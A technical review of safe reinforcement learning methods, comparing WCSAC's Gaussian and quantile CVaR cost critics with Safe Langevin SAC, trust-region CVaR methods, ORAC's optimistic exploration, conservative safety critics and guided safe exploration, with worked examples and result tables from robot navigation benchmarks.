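Suppose a policy has a cost of 100 in a tenth of episodes and 0 in the rest. The mean is 10 and the standard deviation is 30. At α = 0.1, the Gaussian formula gives 10 + 1.755 × 30, or about 63. The true CVaR is 100, because every episode in the worst tenth costs 100. With a budget of 80, WCSAC would accept this policy.

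If the cost is 100 in half the episodes, the mean and the standard deviation are both 50, and the formula gives about 138. The true CVaR is again 100. The estimate is now higher than any cost the policy can incur, and WCSAC would reject the policy even with a budget of 120, which no episode exceeds.

For these all-or-nothing policies, the formula at α = 0.1 underestimates CVaR when between 3.7 and 24.5 percent of episodes are costly, and overestimates it otherwise. The one-in-ten policy is the worst case because its CVaR equals the mean plus three standard deviations, the highest value possible at α = 0.1 for any distribution with a given mean and standard deviation. Replacing 1.755 with 3 would therefore prevent underestimates if the mean and standard deviation were correct, but it would raise the estimate for the second policy to 200.

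### Quantile regression

The τ-quantile of the cost return, C_τ, is the value that the cost return stays at or below with probability τ. Dabney, Rowland and colleagues (2017), in *Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Quantile Regression*, used a technique better known in economics to learn quantiles from samples. For a sampled cost C and a current estimate q, the loss is

ρ_τ(u) = u(τ − 1[u < 0]),  with u = C − q,

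where 1[u < 0] equals 1 if u is negative and 0 otherwise. An estimate that is too low costs τ per unit of error, and one that is too high costs 1 − τ. (The paper's formula is correct, but its prose swaps the two weights.) At τ = 0.9, a sample above the estimate pushes it up with a force of 0.9, and a sample below pushes it down with a force of 0.1. These forces balance when nine samples fall below the estimate for each one above, which is the 90th percentile.

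That algorithm learned a fixed list of quantiles, with one network output for each. Dabney, Ostrovski and colleagues (2018), in *Implicit Quantile Networks for Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, made the fraction τ an input instead, so one network can return any quantile. As *DFAC Framework* (2021) describes, the network expands τ into 64 cosine terms and passes them through a small layer. It then multiplies the result, element by element, with the features it computed from its other inputs.

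Yang and colleagues use such a network as the safety critic. For each transition in a batch, training works as follows:

1. The algorithm draws N fractions τ_i for the current state and action and N′ fractions τ′_j for the next ones, all uniformly between 0 and 1.
2. It samples a next action a′ from the current policy.
3. It computes an error for every pair of fractions: δ_ij = c + γC_τ′_j(s′, a′) − C_τ_i(s, a).
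4. It applies the quantile loss for τ_i to each error, averages over j and sums over i.

The fractions for the next state are drawn uniformly at random because the quantile at such a fraction is a random draw from the distribution. Each target therefore stands in for one observed cost return. Suppose the current cost is 1, γ is 0.99, and the two quantiles drawn for the next state are 0 and 10. The targets are then 1 and 10.9. If the critic currently predicts 5 for both the median and the 0.9-quantile, the two targets push the median estimate equally hard in opposite directions, so it doesn't change. They push the 0.9-quantile estimate up with a net force of 0.8.

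To obtain the CVaR, the algorithm draws K fractions between 1 − α and 1 and averages the critic's quantiles there:

Γ(s, a, α) = (1/K) Σ C_τ̃_k(s, a).

In both all-or-nothing examples, every quantile above 0.9 is 100, so a well-trained critic returns the correct value. The average also remains correct when many episodes tie at the same cost. The actor and the multiplier use this Γ as they used the Gaussian one. But training still draws its fractions from the whole range, so at α = 0.1 only about a tenth of them fall in the part of the distribution that the constraint uses.

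### How the Huber loss can bias the tail

The slope of the quantile loss does not shrink as the error approaches zero, and Dabney and colleagues suspected in 2017 that this could hamper neural networks. They therefore smoothed it. The quantile Huber loss is

|τ − 1[δ < 0]| × δ²/(2h)  if |δ| ≤ h,
|τ − 1[δ < 0]| × (|δ| − h/2)  otherwise.

Researchers usually write the threshold h as κ, but here κ is the Lagrange multiplier. They commonly set h to 1, according to *A Robust Quantile Huber Loss With Interpretable Parameter Adjustment* (2024), and Yang and colleagues also used this value.

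Within the threshold, the loss is an asymmetric squared error, so minimizing it gives a kind of weighted average instead of a quantile. Suppose the discounted cost return is 1 with probability 0.2 and 0 otherwise. Every quantile above 0.8 is 1, and so is the CVaR at α = 0.1. With a threshold of h = 1, the estimate q of the 0.9-quantile satisfies 0.9 × 0.2 × (1 − q) = 0.1 × 0.8 × q, which gives q = 0.69. Averaging the estimates for all fractions from 0.9 to 1 gives a CVaR of 0.83, which is 17 percent too low. If the two possible costs were 0 and 100, the 0.9 estimate would be 99.6 and the bias would hardly matter. But an episode budget of 25 corresponds to a discounted budget of only about 2.5, so a threshold of 1 is large by comparison.

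The error can also grow as it passes from state to state, because the next update treats these compressed values as if they were sampled costs. In *Statistics and Samples in Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, Rowland, Dadashi and colleagues (2019) showed that with a fully squared loss the learned variance collapses towards zero. The Huber version also distorted the distribution in their test on a chain of 15 states. They greatly reduced its error by adding a step called imputation, which finds sample costs consistent with the learned values and uses them as targets. Yang and colleagues mention imputation as a possible remedy but did not use it, and they left the size of the bias to future research.

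Rowland and colleagues proved that, even with the unsmoothed loss, one-step updates cannot in general learn a finite set of quantiles exactly, although they can learn the mean and variance exactly. In principle, then, the Gaussian critic can learn the correct mean and variance but derives the wrong tail from them, while the quantile critic approximates the right tail. Rowland and colleagues' error bound for K fixed quantiles is about 60,000/K when γ = 0.99 and costs are at most 1 per step. The discounted total cost cannot exceed 100 then, so the bound is no practical guarantee, though they found the learned distributions to be accurate in many cases.

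The basic network also doesn't force the 0.95-quantile to be above the 0.9-quantile. *Quantile Q-Learning* (2025) describes two refinements that WCSAC lacks: later networks that enforce this order, and a 2025 network that provably converges to the true distribution as the number of learned statistics grows without limit.

### SpyGame: one peak and two peaks

Yang and colleagues first compared the two critics on a toy problem, SpyGame, in which a spy chooses a risk level a between 0 and 1 for each of a series of missions. A mission's cost represents the traces the spy leaves and is uniform between 0.5a and 1.5a. Its reward is also random and rises with a. In the one-peaked version, every spy completes 100 missions with a budget of 25. The total cost is nearly Gaussian because it is the sum of many independent amounts. In the two-peaked version, the budget is 15, and a spy has to retire if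 its average reward over the first five missions is 0.15 or less. Total costs then cluster around a low value for spies who retire early and a high value for the rest.

They trained small networks for 30,000 steps and ran each final policy for 10,000 episodes. With α = 1, both critics kept the mean cost close to the budget in both versions of the game. With α = 0.1, both met the tail constraint in the one-peaked version, and the quantile critic came closer to the budget without exceeding it. But the one-peaked version is an easy test of the tail constraint. A spy who always chooses a = 0.25 has a mean cost of 25 and a CVaR of only 26.3, so the constraint requires a reduction of about 5 percent.

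In the two-peaked game, the Gaussian version violated the constraint at α = 0.1. In tests with five runs at each of several risk levels, it was safe only for α between 0.7 and 1 and became less safe as α fell. The quantile version was safe at every level tested, although it left more of the budget unused at low α.

Yang and colleagues attribute the failure to the Gaussian formula underestimating the tail, but their reward formula makes this doubtful. Even a spy who always chooses a = 0, which gives the lowest rewards, has only a 22.5 percent chance of early retirement, so at least 77.5 percent of spies belong to the high-cost peak. When costly episodes are that common, the Gaussian formula overestimates CVaR, as in the example where half of the episodes are costly. A critic with the correct mean and variance would therefore have been too strict, unless the surviving spies' costs differed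 widely. Errors in the learned variance are a more likely cause, but the experiment did not measure them.

### Ten seeds on three navigation tasks

The larger test used StaticEnv with a budget of 8, and PointGoal1 and CarButton1 with a budget of 25 each. Yang and colleagues trained every algorithm with ten random seeds, for 1.5 million steps on StaticEnv and 4.5 million on the other two. Each cell below gives the mean return, the mean cost and the CVaR of cost at α = 0.5, all undiscounted. PPO-Lagrangian is an on-policy method that constrains the mean.

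| Algorithm | StaticEnv | PointGoal1 | CarButton1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 0.87 / 18.5 / 19.1 | 28.85 / 62.8 / 71.6 | 21.36 / 201.1 / 247.1 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | −0.76 / 6.3 / 8.9 | 17.81 / 24.5 / 30.1 | 0.45 / 26.2 / 35.1 |
| SAC-Lagrangian | 0.75 / 8.0 / 13.4 | 23.08 / 40.4 / 61.2 | 11.45 / 65.0 / 80.9 |
| Gaussian WCSAC, α = 0.5 | 0.66 / 6.2 / 7.3 | 19.50 / 37.2 / 38.3 | 7.06 / 58.5 / 63.0 |
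| Quantile WCSAC, α = 1 | 0.46 / 7.8 / 9.6 | 15.46 / 23.4 / 28.7 | 1.40 / 24.0 / 32.3 |
| Quantile WCSAC, α = 0.5 | 0.40 / 5.1 / 7.2 | 9.23 / 20.8 / 22.6 | 0.64 / 16.0 / 20.1 |

Only the two quantile versions met their own constraint on all three tasks. On PointGoal1, tightening α from 1 to 0.5 lowered the return from 15.46 to 9.23 and the CVaR from 28.7 to 22.6. PPO-Lagrangian also met the average constraint on this task and had a higher return than either quantile version, but it learned more slowly. On CarButton1, the safe policies barely performed the task. The quantile version at α = 0.5 had a return of 0.64, compared with 21.36 for plain SAC, and left a fifth of its tail budget unused.

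The tail figures need some caution. On StaticEnv, plain SAC averaged 18.5 unsafe steps over all episodes and 19.1 over the worst half, so its best half must have averaged about 18. In the 2021 experiment on almost the same map, SAC's best half averaged less than 1. On PointGoal1, the quantile version's best and worst halves at α = 0.5 averaged 19.0 and 22.6, a surprisingly small gap given that the layout changes in every episode. One possible explanation is that the analysis averaged groups of episodes before ranking them, which would make the tails look milder than they were but would not affect the mean costs.

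### Why the Gaussian version stopped improving while unsafe

At α = 1, both versions are supposed to enforce the same limit on expected cost, yet the Gaussian version (SAC-Lagrangian) ended PointGoal1 at a mean cost of 40.4 and the quantile version at 23.4. The Gaussian version must have estimated the mean poorly, because a wrong assumption about the shape of the distribution cannot explain that gap.

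An underestimate would also explain why κ settled at a small value while the policy was still over budget, at both α = 0.5 and α = 1. Using α = 0.5 adds 0.8 predicted standard deviations to the estimate, but this reduced the mean cost on PointGoal1 only to 37.2. In the quantile runs, κ swung widely early in training before the policy became safe.

It is less clear why the quantile critic predicted cost better. Yang and colleagues hypothesise that quantile regression improves exploration and prevents overfitting, but did not test this. In their conclusion they blame a multiplier that updates too slowly, which is hard to reconcile with plots showing that it converges quickly.

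An ablation by Kim, Heo and Oh in *SafeTAC* suggests that the critic's training targets matter. SafeTAC is an off-policy algorithm with an entropy bonus and the same Gaussian CVaR formula, but its cost targets combine observed costs over many steps. WCSAC's targets combine one observed cost with the critic's own prediction of later costs. When Kim and colleagues switched SafeTAC to one-step targets on a Point navigation task, total violations during training rose from 119,000 to 180,000. The score, which is the reward divided by one plus the number of violations, fell from 10.1 to about zero. So a Gaussian critic can work much better with less biased targets.

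Later SAC-based designs mostly kept the quantile critic. *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) combines one with more exploratory data collection. *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (2026) trains several cost critics and discards their lowest quantiles, which counteracts the tendency to underestimate cost. However, some quantile critics have failed on navigation tasks in later tests.

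### Safe Langevin SAC

Another remedy is to stop using the critic to set the multiplier. Keswani, Jain and Bhattacharyya (2026), in *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic*, keep the implicit quantile network and use its CVaR in the actor's loss, as WCSAC does. The multiplier, however, follows the costs of recent episodes:

κ ← max(0, κ + η(CVaR_α(recent episode costs) − d)),

where η is a step size and α is 0.5 in the main experiments. If recent episodes cost 20 on average but the worst half averaged 30, a budget of 25 makes κ rise.

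This rule avoids several weaknesses of WCSAC. A critic that underestimates cost can no longer switch off the penalty. The algorithm adds up costs over whole episodes, so the budget doesn't need to be converted to a discounted one. Differences between starting positions or layouts also count towards the tail. But the actor still relies on the critic to identify dangerous actions, so a large κ helps only if the critic ranks actions correctly. The recent episodes also come from slightly older policies.

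The method is named after the Langevin dynamics used to train its reward critics, which adds random noise to every update of a network's weights. Keswani and colleagues apply it to three pairs of reward critics to keep the networks different from one another and to move them out of narrow minima that generalise poorly. The algorithm takes the smaller prediction from each pair and averages the three results. The cost critic trains without added noise. When Keswani and colleagues added noise to it, its learning became unstable and the policy less reliably safe.

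They also bound the error in CVaR. If the root mean square error of the critic's quantiles is e, the estimated CVaR is off by at most e/√α, which is 1.4e at α = 0.5 and 3.2e at α = 0.1, so low risk levels need a more accurate critic. But e is unknown in practice, and their evidence that it is small is a low training loss. That loss compares the critic with targets built from its own predictions, so it can be low even when the critic is wrong about the true costs.

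The experiments covered ten Safety-Gymnasium tasks with a cost budget of 25, five seeds and 30 evaluation episodes. WCSAC used its quantile critic, also at α = 0.5. The last column gives the highest return that any of the five competing off-policy methods achieved while keeping its mean cost within the budget.

| Task | WCSAC: return / mean cost | Safe Langevin SAC: return / mean cost | Best competing return within budget |
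|---|---|---|---|
| Ant velocity | 2,846 / 10.6 | 3,104 / 3.6 | 2,846 |
| HalfCheetah velocity | 2,814 / 0.0 | 2,828 / 0.0 | 2,814 |
| Walker2d velocity | 2,705 / 29.1 | 3,004 / 5.1 | 2,873 |
| Swimmer velocity | 18.2 / 16.3 | 13.1 / 2.4 | 21.2 |
| Humanoid velocity | 2,995 / 7.2 | 5,184 / 0.0 | 5,428 |
| Hopper velocity | 1,040 / 15.4 | 1,293 / 12.5 | 1,040 |
| CarCircle1 | 17.0 / 15.8 | 17.7 / 8.9 | 28.4 |
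| CarGoal1 | 10.3 / 6.8 | 22.2 / 10.1 | 23.9 |
| PointCircle1 | 36.4 / 10.7 | 46.7 / 19.2 | 69.6 |
| PointGoal1 | 5.5 / 3.2 | 11.0 / 16.9 | 16.4 |

Safe Langevin SAC kept its mean cost within the budget on all ten tasks and had the lowest cost on seven, counting a tie on HalfCheetah. It had the highest return within the budget on four tasks, all of them velocity tasks. On each of the four navigation tasks, a competitor that constrains only the mean cost had a higher return while staying within the budget. WCSAC had a lower cost than Safe Langevin SAC on CarGoal1 and PointGoal1, but about half the return. WCSAC was too cautious on PointGoal1, where it used an eighth of its budget, although its Gaussian version had been too lax on the task of the same name in 2022.

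These are all mean costs. Keswani and colleagues report no tail cost for the final policies, although their algorithm computes one from recent episodes throughout training. The averages can also hide unsafe seeds. On Hopper, for example, the cost was 12.5 with a reported spread of ±23.4. They did not test the quantile critic with both kinds of multiplier update, so the gain from using observed costs is unknown. Their other tests showed that the noise improved returns over an ordinary optimiser, and that lower values of the risk level α reduced the average cost with little loss of return. In a driving simulator with a much stricter budget of 0.1, none of the methods met the constraint, though Safe Langevin SAC and WCSAC came closest.

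### Limiting each policy change instead

*Efficient Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Trust Region Conditional Value at Risk* (Kim and Oh, 2022) removes the multiplier. Its algorithm, off-policy TRC, has no entropy bonus and is not a version of SAC, but it learns from a replay buffer and constrains the same Gaussian CVaR. At each update, it looks for the policy with the highest estimated return among those that keep the estimated CVaR within the budget and lie within a trust region, a small neighbourhood of the old policy. If no policy in that neighbourhood meets the budget, the algorithm ignores reward and moves towards a lower CVaR.

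The size of the neighbourhood depends on the replay data. To predict the costs of a candidate policy, the algorithm reweights stored actions by how much more or less likely the candidate is to choose them. The predictions become unreliable when the current policy differs greatly from the ones that collected the data, so the neighbourhood shrinks towards zero. Kim and Oh prove a bound on the prediction error, but they leave the error term out of the practical algorithm because it would make the steps too small.

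Their variance also covers more than WCSAC's, because they compute it over all starting states together. For the robot whose cost depends only on its starting position, their measure at α = 0.1 is 86.5 (ignoring discounting), much closer to the true 100 than WCSAC's 10. The remaining gap comes from the Gaussian assumption, which they keep. They use α = 0.125, the level at which a Gaussian's CVaR equals its 95th percentile.

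Kim and Oh tested the method with five seeds on two locomotion tasks, three modified Safety Gym tasks and a simulation of the Jackal, a wheeled robot. Off-policy TRC at α = 0.125 and at α = 1 achieved the highest scores and the fewest total violations in simulation. The tail constraint reduced violations further on three tasks but made little difference on the two with the least stable robots. On a real Jackal, the α = 0.125 policy completed ten episodes without a violation. WCSAC learned to stand still in the Doggo and simulated Jackal tasks, and Kim and Oh attribute this to WCSAC's multiplier.

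The SafeTAC comparison is more controlled because Kim and colleagues changed only the update rule. On the Point task, the trust-region version scored 10.11 and the multiplier version scored −0.15, with nearly the same total violations (119,000 and 118,000). The multiplier version had learned to be cautious but had not learned the task. This is one task and one implementation, and a better-tuned multiplier might have done better. Both trust-region papers report violation counts but not the cost of the worst episodes, so their results cannot show whether the tail constraint held.

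## Exploring under a safety constraint

A cost critic learns only from actions that the agent has tried. SAC keeps the policy random so that the agent tries varied actions, which helps it find good behaviour but is risky near a hazard. A strict tail constraint, in contrast, can make the agent so cautious that it never finds the safe way to do its task.

### Entropy versus safety

Suppose a robot tries to stay 0.2 away from a hazard as it drives past. At each step, its random actions push it off course by a Gaussian amount with a standard deviation of 0.1. The robot enters the hazard if it strays more than two standard deviations towards it, which has a probability of about 2.3 percent per step. If the steps are independent, the chance of entering at least once in 100 steps is about 90 percent. Halving the standard deviation or doubling the distance would reduce that chance to 0.3 percent.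 A real robot can often correct a small deviation at the next step, so its risk would be lower, but it still has to choose between acting less randomly and taking a wider detour.

SAC's entropy floor limits the first option. The common floor of −1 per action dimension corresponds to a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.09, and reducing that to 0.05 would lower the entropy to about −1.6. But a single entropy temperature enforces the floor only on average over states, so the policy can act with less noise near a hazard if it is more random elsewhere. In *Risk Aversion and Guided Exploration in Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Yang (2023) repeats the advice given with WCSAC to set a low floor or none, because a safe policy must be free to become almost deterministic.

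The tail constraint also discourages random actions near hazards. *Refined Risk Management in Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Distributional Safety Critic* (Yang, Simão and colleagues, 2022) attributes the spread of the cost return to randomness in both the policy and the environment. A less random policy therefore has a lower predicted tail cost, which reduces the penalty weighted by the multiplier κ.

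Kim and colleagues instead change the kind of entropy. SAC's ideal policy gives every action some probability, including pointless ones that could leave a robot in a situation it cannot escape. Their algorithm, SafeTAC, uses Tsallis entropy, which generalises SAC's entropy with an index q. Setting q = 1 gives SAC's entropy, and higher values can stop the policy from sampling such actions. On a simulated Jackal robot, raising q from 1 to 1.2 reduced total violations during training from 385,000 to 223,000 and almost doubled the score. The same change made little difference on the Point and Car robots. A trust-region method with no entropy bonus had fewer violations than SafeTAC on Point and Jackal, but scored lower on Car and Doggo.

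Published costs can also depend on whether the test uses the random policy or only its mean action. WCSAC collects its training data with random actions, and its constraint applies to that random policy. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* tests the mean action, which is the right test for a robot that will operate without noise. In the hazard example, a mean-action test would measure no cost, although the random policy enters the hazard in 90 percent of episodes.

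Removing the randomness does not always make a policy safer. In the two-step problem with a budget of 1.95, the best policy under the average constraint moves at the first step and moves again with probability 0.95. An agent that always took the more probable action would move twice and exceed the budget every time.

### How caution can stop learning

A critic's overestimate of a route's cost can persist because the agent avoids the route, whereas an underestimate leads the agent to take the route and collect data that could correct the error. A tail penalty makes mistaken avoidance more likely because it adds predicted spread to the predicted mean, and both are mostly guesses early in training. For example, a route that always costs 4 is safe under a tail budget of 5. But if the critic wrongly predicts a standard deviation of 1, the Gaussian formula at α = 0.05 gives a tail cost of 6.1,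 and the agent learns to avoid the route.

*Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, by McCarthy, Marinescu and colleagues, demonstrates the problem in a small maze with two paths to a goal. The short path crosses a cell where a guard is sometimes present. Crossing has a cost of 2 without the guard and 20 with it, and the agent cannot see in advance whether the guard is there. The long path always has a cost of 4. Each of the first 32 steps gives a reward of −1, and reaching the goal gives a reward of 16. The cost budget is 5 and α is 0.05.

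The short path has an average cost of 4.7 when a guard appears in 15 percent of episodes and 3.8 when one appears in 10 percent. Both averages are within the budget, so SAC-Lagrangian should take the short path, and it did in all ten runs of each setting. The CVaR of the short path is 20 in both settings, so a tail-constrained agent should take the long path. WCSAC found the long path in only six of ten runs in the 15 percent setting and three of ten in the 10 percent setting. The agents that failed typically took neither path and missed the reward for reaching the goal.

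McCarthy and colleagues attribute the failures to an overestimated cost for the long path. They infer this from the agent's behaviour, and other causes are possible. Kim and colleagues, for instance, blame an excessive multiplier for similar behaviour on a real Jackal robot. In that test, WCSAC had no violations but earned a total reward of 1.9, compared with 21.4 for SafeTAC. An overestimated cost would also raise the multiplier, so the two explanations are compatible.

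### Randomness and ignorance

The maze involves two kinds of uncertainty. Whether the guard will appear in the next episode is random, and more experience won't change that. This is called aleatoric uncertainty. The agent can learn how often the guard appears, and its uncertainty about that is called epistemic because it comes from a lack of data. If the guard is there in 15 percent of episodes, an agent has a 61 percent chance of crossing three times without meeting one. It has then seen only costs of 2 and has no evidence of the danger.

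WCSAC's critics describe only the randomness, so their predicted distribution looks the same whether it is based on three crossings or three thousand. To estimate ignorance, researchers often train an ensemble of critics on the same data from different starting weights. The critics' predictions tend to be similar for familiar actions and to differ for unfamiliar ones. In Safe Langevin SAC, Keswani and colleagues use an ensemble for reward but not for cost. *SHAPO* (2026) instead addresses ignorance in the policy network by making each update pessimistic about the uncertainty in the network's weights. In its tests, this mattered more for safe exploration than treating the critic in the same way.

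An agent can either explore unfamiliar actions or avoid them. McCarthy and colleagues' algorithm, Optimistic Risk-averse Actor Critic (ORAC), explores them.

### Optimistic exploration with ORAC

ORAC keeps WCSAC's training of the policy and changes how the agent collects data. It trains two reward critics and an ensemble of quantile cost critics, two in the maze and five in the larger tests. At each step, it computes an optimistic estimate of the reward,

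Q̂_r(s, a) = mean of Q_r + k_r × (standard deviation of Q_r),

where the mean and standard deviation are taken across the critics and k_r sets the degree of optimism. For cost, optimism means a lower estimate. ORAC subtracts k_c standard deviations from the mean prediction for each quantile, then averages the quantiles in the worst fraction α to get an optimistic tail cost Γ̂. The agent thus remains averse to known randomness but gives unfamiliar actions the benefit of the doubt.

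Suppose that five critics predict tail costs of 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7 for an action and that the budget is 4.5. The average prediction of 5 exceeds the budget. The standard deviation is 1.4, so with k_c = 1 the optimistic tail cost is 3.6, which is within it. ORAC also adjusts the weight on cost during exploration:

κ_E = max(0, κ − (d − Γ̂)).

If κ is 2, the weight falls to 1.1 and the agent becomes more likely to try the action. If the optimistic estimate is over budget, the weight rises. A weakness of this formula is that the adjustment depends on the scale used to measure costs, because κ is a penalty per unit of cost while d − Γ̂ is an amount of cost.

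ORAC then builds a separate exploratory policy by shifting the mean action μ of the policy it is training, the target policy:

μ_E = μ + δ Σg / √(gᵀΣg).

Here g is the gradient of Q̂_r − κ_E Γ̂ with respect to the action, and Σ is the covariance of the target policy's actions. The shift follows g and is larger in dimensions where the policy is already more random, but it doesn't change the spread of the actions. The exploratory policy is used only to collect data, and the optimistic estimates never enter the target policy's loss. If an unfamiliar action turns out to be costly, the critics learn this and their disagreement shrinks, so the exploratory policy becomes less likely to choose it.

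The parameter δ limits how much the two policies can differ, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For a single action dimension, δ is the number of standard deviations by which the mean moves, and the KL divergence is δ²/2. In the experiments, δ started at 4 and fell steadily to zero. With action noise of 0.1, the first shifts could therefore be as large as 0.4, twice the distance to the hazard in the earlier example.

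ORAC takes this construction from Optimistic Actor-Critic, an algorithm for problems without a cost constraint. *Off-policy Reinforcement Learning with Optimistic Exploration and Distribution Correction* (2021) argues that the KL limit partly undermines optimistic exploration by keeping it close to a policy trained on conservative estimates. It drops the limit and corrects for the resulting mismatch in the data. Under a safety constraint, however, the limit also restricts how far the agent can deviate from that policy based on an optimistic estimate.

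### What ORAC achieved

In the maze, ORAC found the long path in all ten runs with the more frequent guard and in eight of ten with the rarer one. Across both settings, ORAC succeeded in 18 of 20 runs and WCSAC in 9 of 20, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. With the more frequent guard, ORAC also found the path sooner on average, in 230,000 steps against 308,000, but these averages count every failed run as 500,000 steps. WCSAC's six successful runs in that setting averaged only 180,000 steps, so optimism made success there more likely but not faster.

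McCarthy and colleagues also tested on PointGoal1 and PointButton1, with a budget of 10 and episodes shortened to 400 steps. They trained ten seeds for 5 million steps each and tested every final policy for 100 episodes. Each cell below gives the mean return, the mean cost and the CVaR of cost, all undiscounted. The CVaR is computed at the risk level in the first column, except for SAC-Lagrangian, where α = 0.5.

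| Algorithm | PointGoal1 | PointButton1 |
|---|---|---|
| SAC-Lagrangian | 35.1 / 15.5 / 25.4 | 14.6 / 19.7 / 29.4 |
| WCSAC, α = 0.5 | 33.8 / 5.0 / 8.7 | 14.2 / 6.7 / 11.9 |
| ORAC, α = 0.5 | 34.2 / 4.9 / 8.9 | 13.9 / 5.4 / 9.6 |
| WCSAC, α = 0.25 | 32.1 / 3.9 / 10.6 | 10.1 / 4.7 / 11.4 |
| ORAC, α = 0.25 | 32.8 / 3.9 / 10.0 | 11.2 / 4.7 / 12.7 |

ORAC met its tail budget in three of the four cases and WCSAC in one. But the margins are small. On PointButton1 at α = 0.25, for example, the returns were 11.2 ± 3.1 for ORAC and 10.1 ± 3.7 for WCSAC, so the difference could easily be noise. The layout changes in every episode of these tasks, which may give even a cautious agent enough variety to learn from.

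Both algorithms in the table calculate CVaR with the minimisation formula given earlier and learn its threshold g during training, whereas the original WCSAC averages the upper quantiles. McCarthy and colleagues made this change because averaging worked badly. In a five-seed comparison at α = 0.5, the new calculation reduced the tail cost from 14.3 to 9.0 on PointGoal1 and from 25.8 to 13.0 on PointButton1. The new calculation seems to have mattered more than the optimism.

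ORAC was also sensitive to its settings. On PointButton1 at α = 0.5, the chosen values of k_r = 4 and k_c = 1 gave a tail cost of 9.6. In tests with four seeds, raising or lowering either value pushed the tail cost over the budget, to between 10.3 and 14.3. The number of cost critics had no consistent effect at this risk level. ORAC met the budget with two or five critics but exceeded it with three or eight.

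The clearest gain outside the maze came in CityLearn, a simulation in which the agent controls a building's temperature and battery through random power cuts. The cost measures deviations from a comfortable temperature, with a budget of 720 per simulated month and α = 0.05. ORAC improved the return from WCSAC's −1,418 to −1,299, with nearly the same tail cost (703 and 700). SAC-Lagrangian had a much better return, −606, but its tail cost of 861 was over the budget.

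Optimism may not be needed everywhere, since a later ORAC variant, OQ-SAC, reached safe operating points in locomotion without optimism. ORAC's penalty on predicted tail cost steers data collection towards lower-cost actions but does not enforce the budget. McCarthy and colleagues state that ORAC aims for a safe final policy and does not guarantee safe exploration.

*Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* introduces COX-Q. Where the predicted cost is within budget, the algorithm follows the optimistic reward estimate but shortens any step that would push the predicted cost over budget. If the predicted cost is 2.0, the budget is 2.5 and a full step would add 1.0, COX-Q takes half the step. Where the predicted cost is already over budget, it looks for a direction that raises reward and lowers cost. It also reduces the maximum step size when recent observed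 costs are too high. All of this relies on reasonable cost predictions, and according to the paper, the control is ineffective early in training, when the critics have little data.

### Treating unfamiliar actions as dangerous

A conservative safety critic errs in the other direction. Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, consider failures that end an episode, such as a walking robot falling over. Their critic Q_c(s, a) predicts the probability of failure, and its loss deliberately pushes some predictions upward:

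J(Q_c) = ½ E[(Q_c − y)²] − w(E_π[Q_c] − E_buffer[Q_c]).

The first term is the usual squared error against a target y. The second, with weight w, raises predictions for actions that the current policy would choose and lowers them for actions in the stored data. For an action that is equally common in both, the two effects cancel. The predicted risk therefore rises most for actions that the policy favours but has rarely tried, which makes the estimate pessimistic where data are scarce. The method does not use a tail measure for randomness, which would add little when the outcome is a single yes-or-no failure.

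The critic then filters actions before the robot carries them out:

1. The agent samples an action from its policy.
2. It executes the action if the predicted failure probability is below a threshold.
3. Otherwise it samples again, up to 100 times.
4. If no action passes, it takes the one with the lowest predicted risk.

The threshold is (1 − γ) times the gap between the permitted failure probability and the failure rate in the previous round of training. If the permitted probability is 3 percent, the observed rate is 1 percent and γ = 0.99, the threshold is 0.0002. More failures in one round therefore make the filter stricter in the next. The separate policy update uses a trust region and a Lagrange multiplier, and the method is not a version of SAC.

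Bharadhwaj and colleagues prove a bound on the failure probability after each update. The bound adds several error terms to the permitted probability, and one of them grows with 1/(1 − γ)². At γ = 0.99 and a trust-region size of 0.01, this term is 1,400 times the largest expected change in failure risk at any state. Unless that change is tiny or the critic's overestimate offsets the term, the bound exceeds 100 percent and so places no limit on the failure probability.

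In simulated navigation, robot-arm and walking tasks, with four seeds and a permitted failure probability of 3 percent, the method had fewer failures during training than constrained policy optimization, an unconstrained algorithm and a safety critic based on an ensemble. It reduced failures by up to 50 percent, with comparable or better task reward. Even with the permitted probability set to zero, the robots failed quite often at first, and their failure rate took about 500 episodes to fall below the threshold. Bharadhwaj and colleagues consider some failures unavoidable, because the critic starts with no information about what failure looks like.

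McCarthy and colleagues object that such filters may make exploration too conservative in complex environments. The concern is reasonable given what happened to WCSAC in the maze, but neither paper compares ORAC with a conservative critic. McCarthy and colleagues also say that such methods require prior knowledge or a safe starting policy. But the conservative critic generally needs only a signal that a failure has occurred, although the walking robot did start with a controller trained to keep it standing.

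### Learning from a safe guide

Yang argues in the dissertation that an agent learning from scratch has no guarantee of staying safe, so it needs some prior knowledge. Yang, Simão and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning by Guided Safe Exploration*, provide this knowledge through a policy called the guide. They train it with SAC-Lagrangian in a laboratory or simulator, where violations do no harm. The guide receives the safety cost but no task reward. Instead, it is rewarded for the distance it moves at each step, which encourages it to cover more ground.

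A second policy, the student, then learns the real task. At first it behaves unsafely, so Yang and colleagues add κ log π_guide(a|s) to its reward, which favours actions the guide is likely to choose. The weight κ is the safety multiplier, so the student imitates the guide more closely while its safety cost exceeds the limit and less closely as that cost falls.

The guide also intervenes directly. In the version that worked best, the student controls the robot from the start of each episode until the first unsafe step, and the guide controls it for the rest. Some of the data come from the guide, so the algorithm gives less weight to actions that the student would be unlikely to take.

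Yang and colleagues tested this on three Safety Gym maps with ten seeds each. The guided method stayed within the budget throughout training on the target task. A competing method did too, but it relied on an expert already trained for the task. SAC-Lagrangian started out unsafe on every map and never became safe on the hardest one, where all objects change position in each episode. Starting it from a pretrained safe policy did not solve the problem and sometimes made it worse, because the policy changed as soon as it received the new reward.

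Further tests separated the guide's two roles. When the student collected all the data, it eventually reached a safe policy but violated the budget early on. Training was safe when the guide collected all the data instead, but the student did not learn a safe and effective policy. Without the reward for movement, the guide stayed safe but explored less, and the student needed more data to learn the task.

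The guide makes up for the student's ignorance without measuring it, and it constrains the expected cost, not the tail of the cost distribution. Its safety carries over to the real task only if actions have the same costs there as in the laboratory. The results also don't count the violations and data needed to train the guide. Waiting for the first unsafe step is acceptable only when the budget allows a few such steps, so it would not help a robot whose first mistake is a fall.

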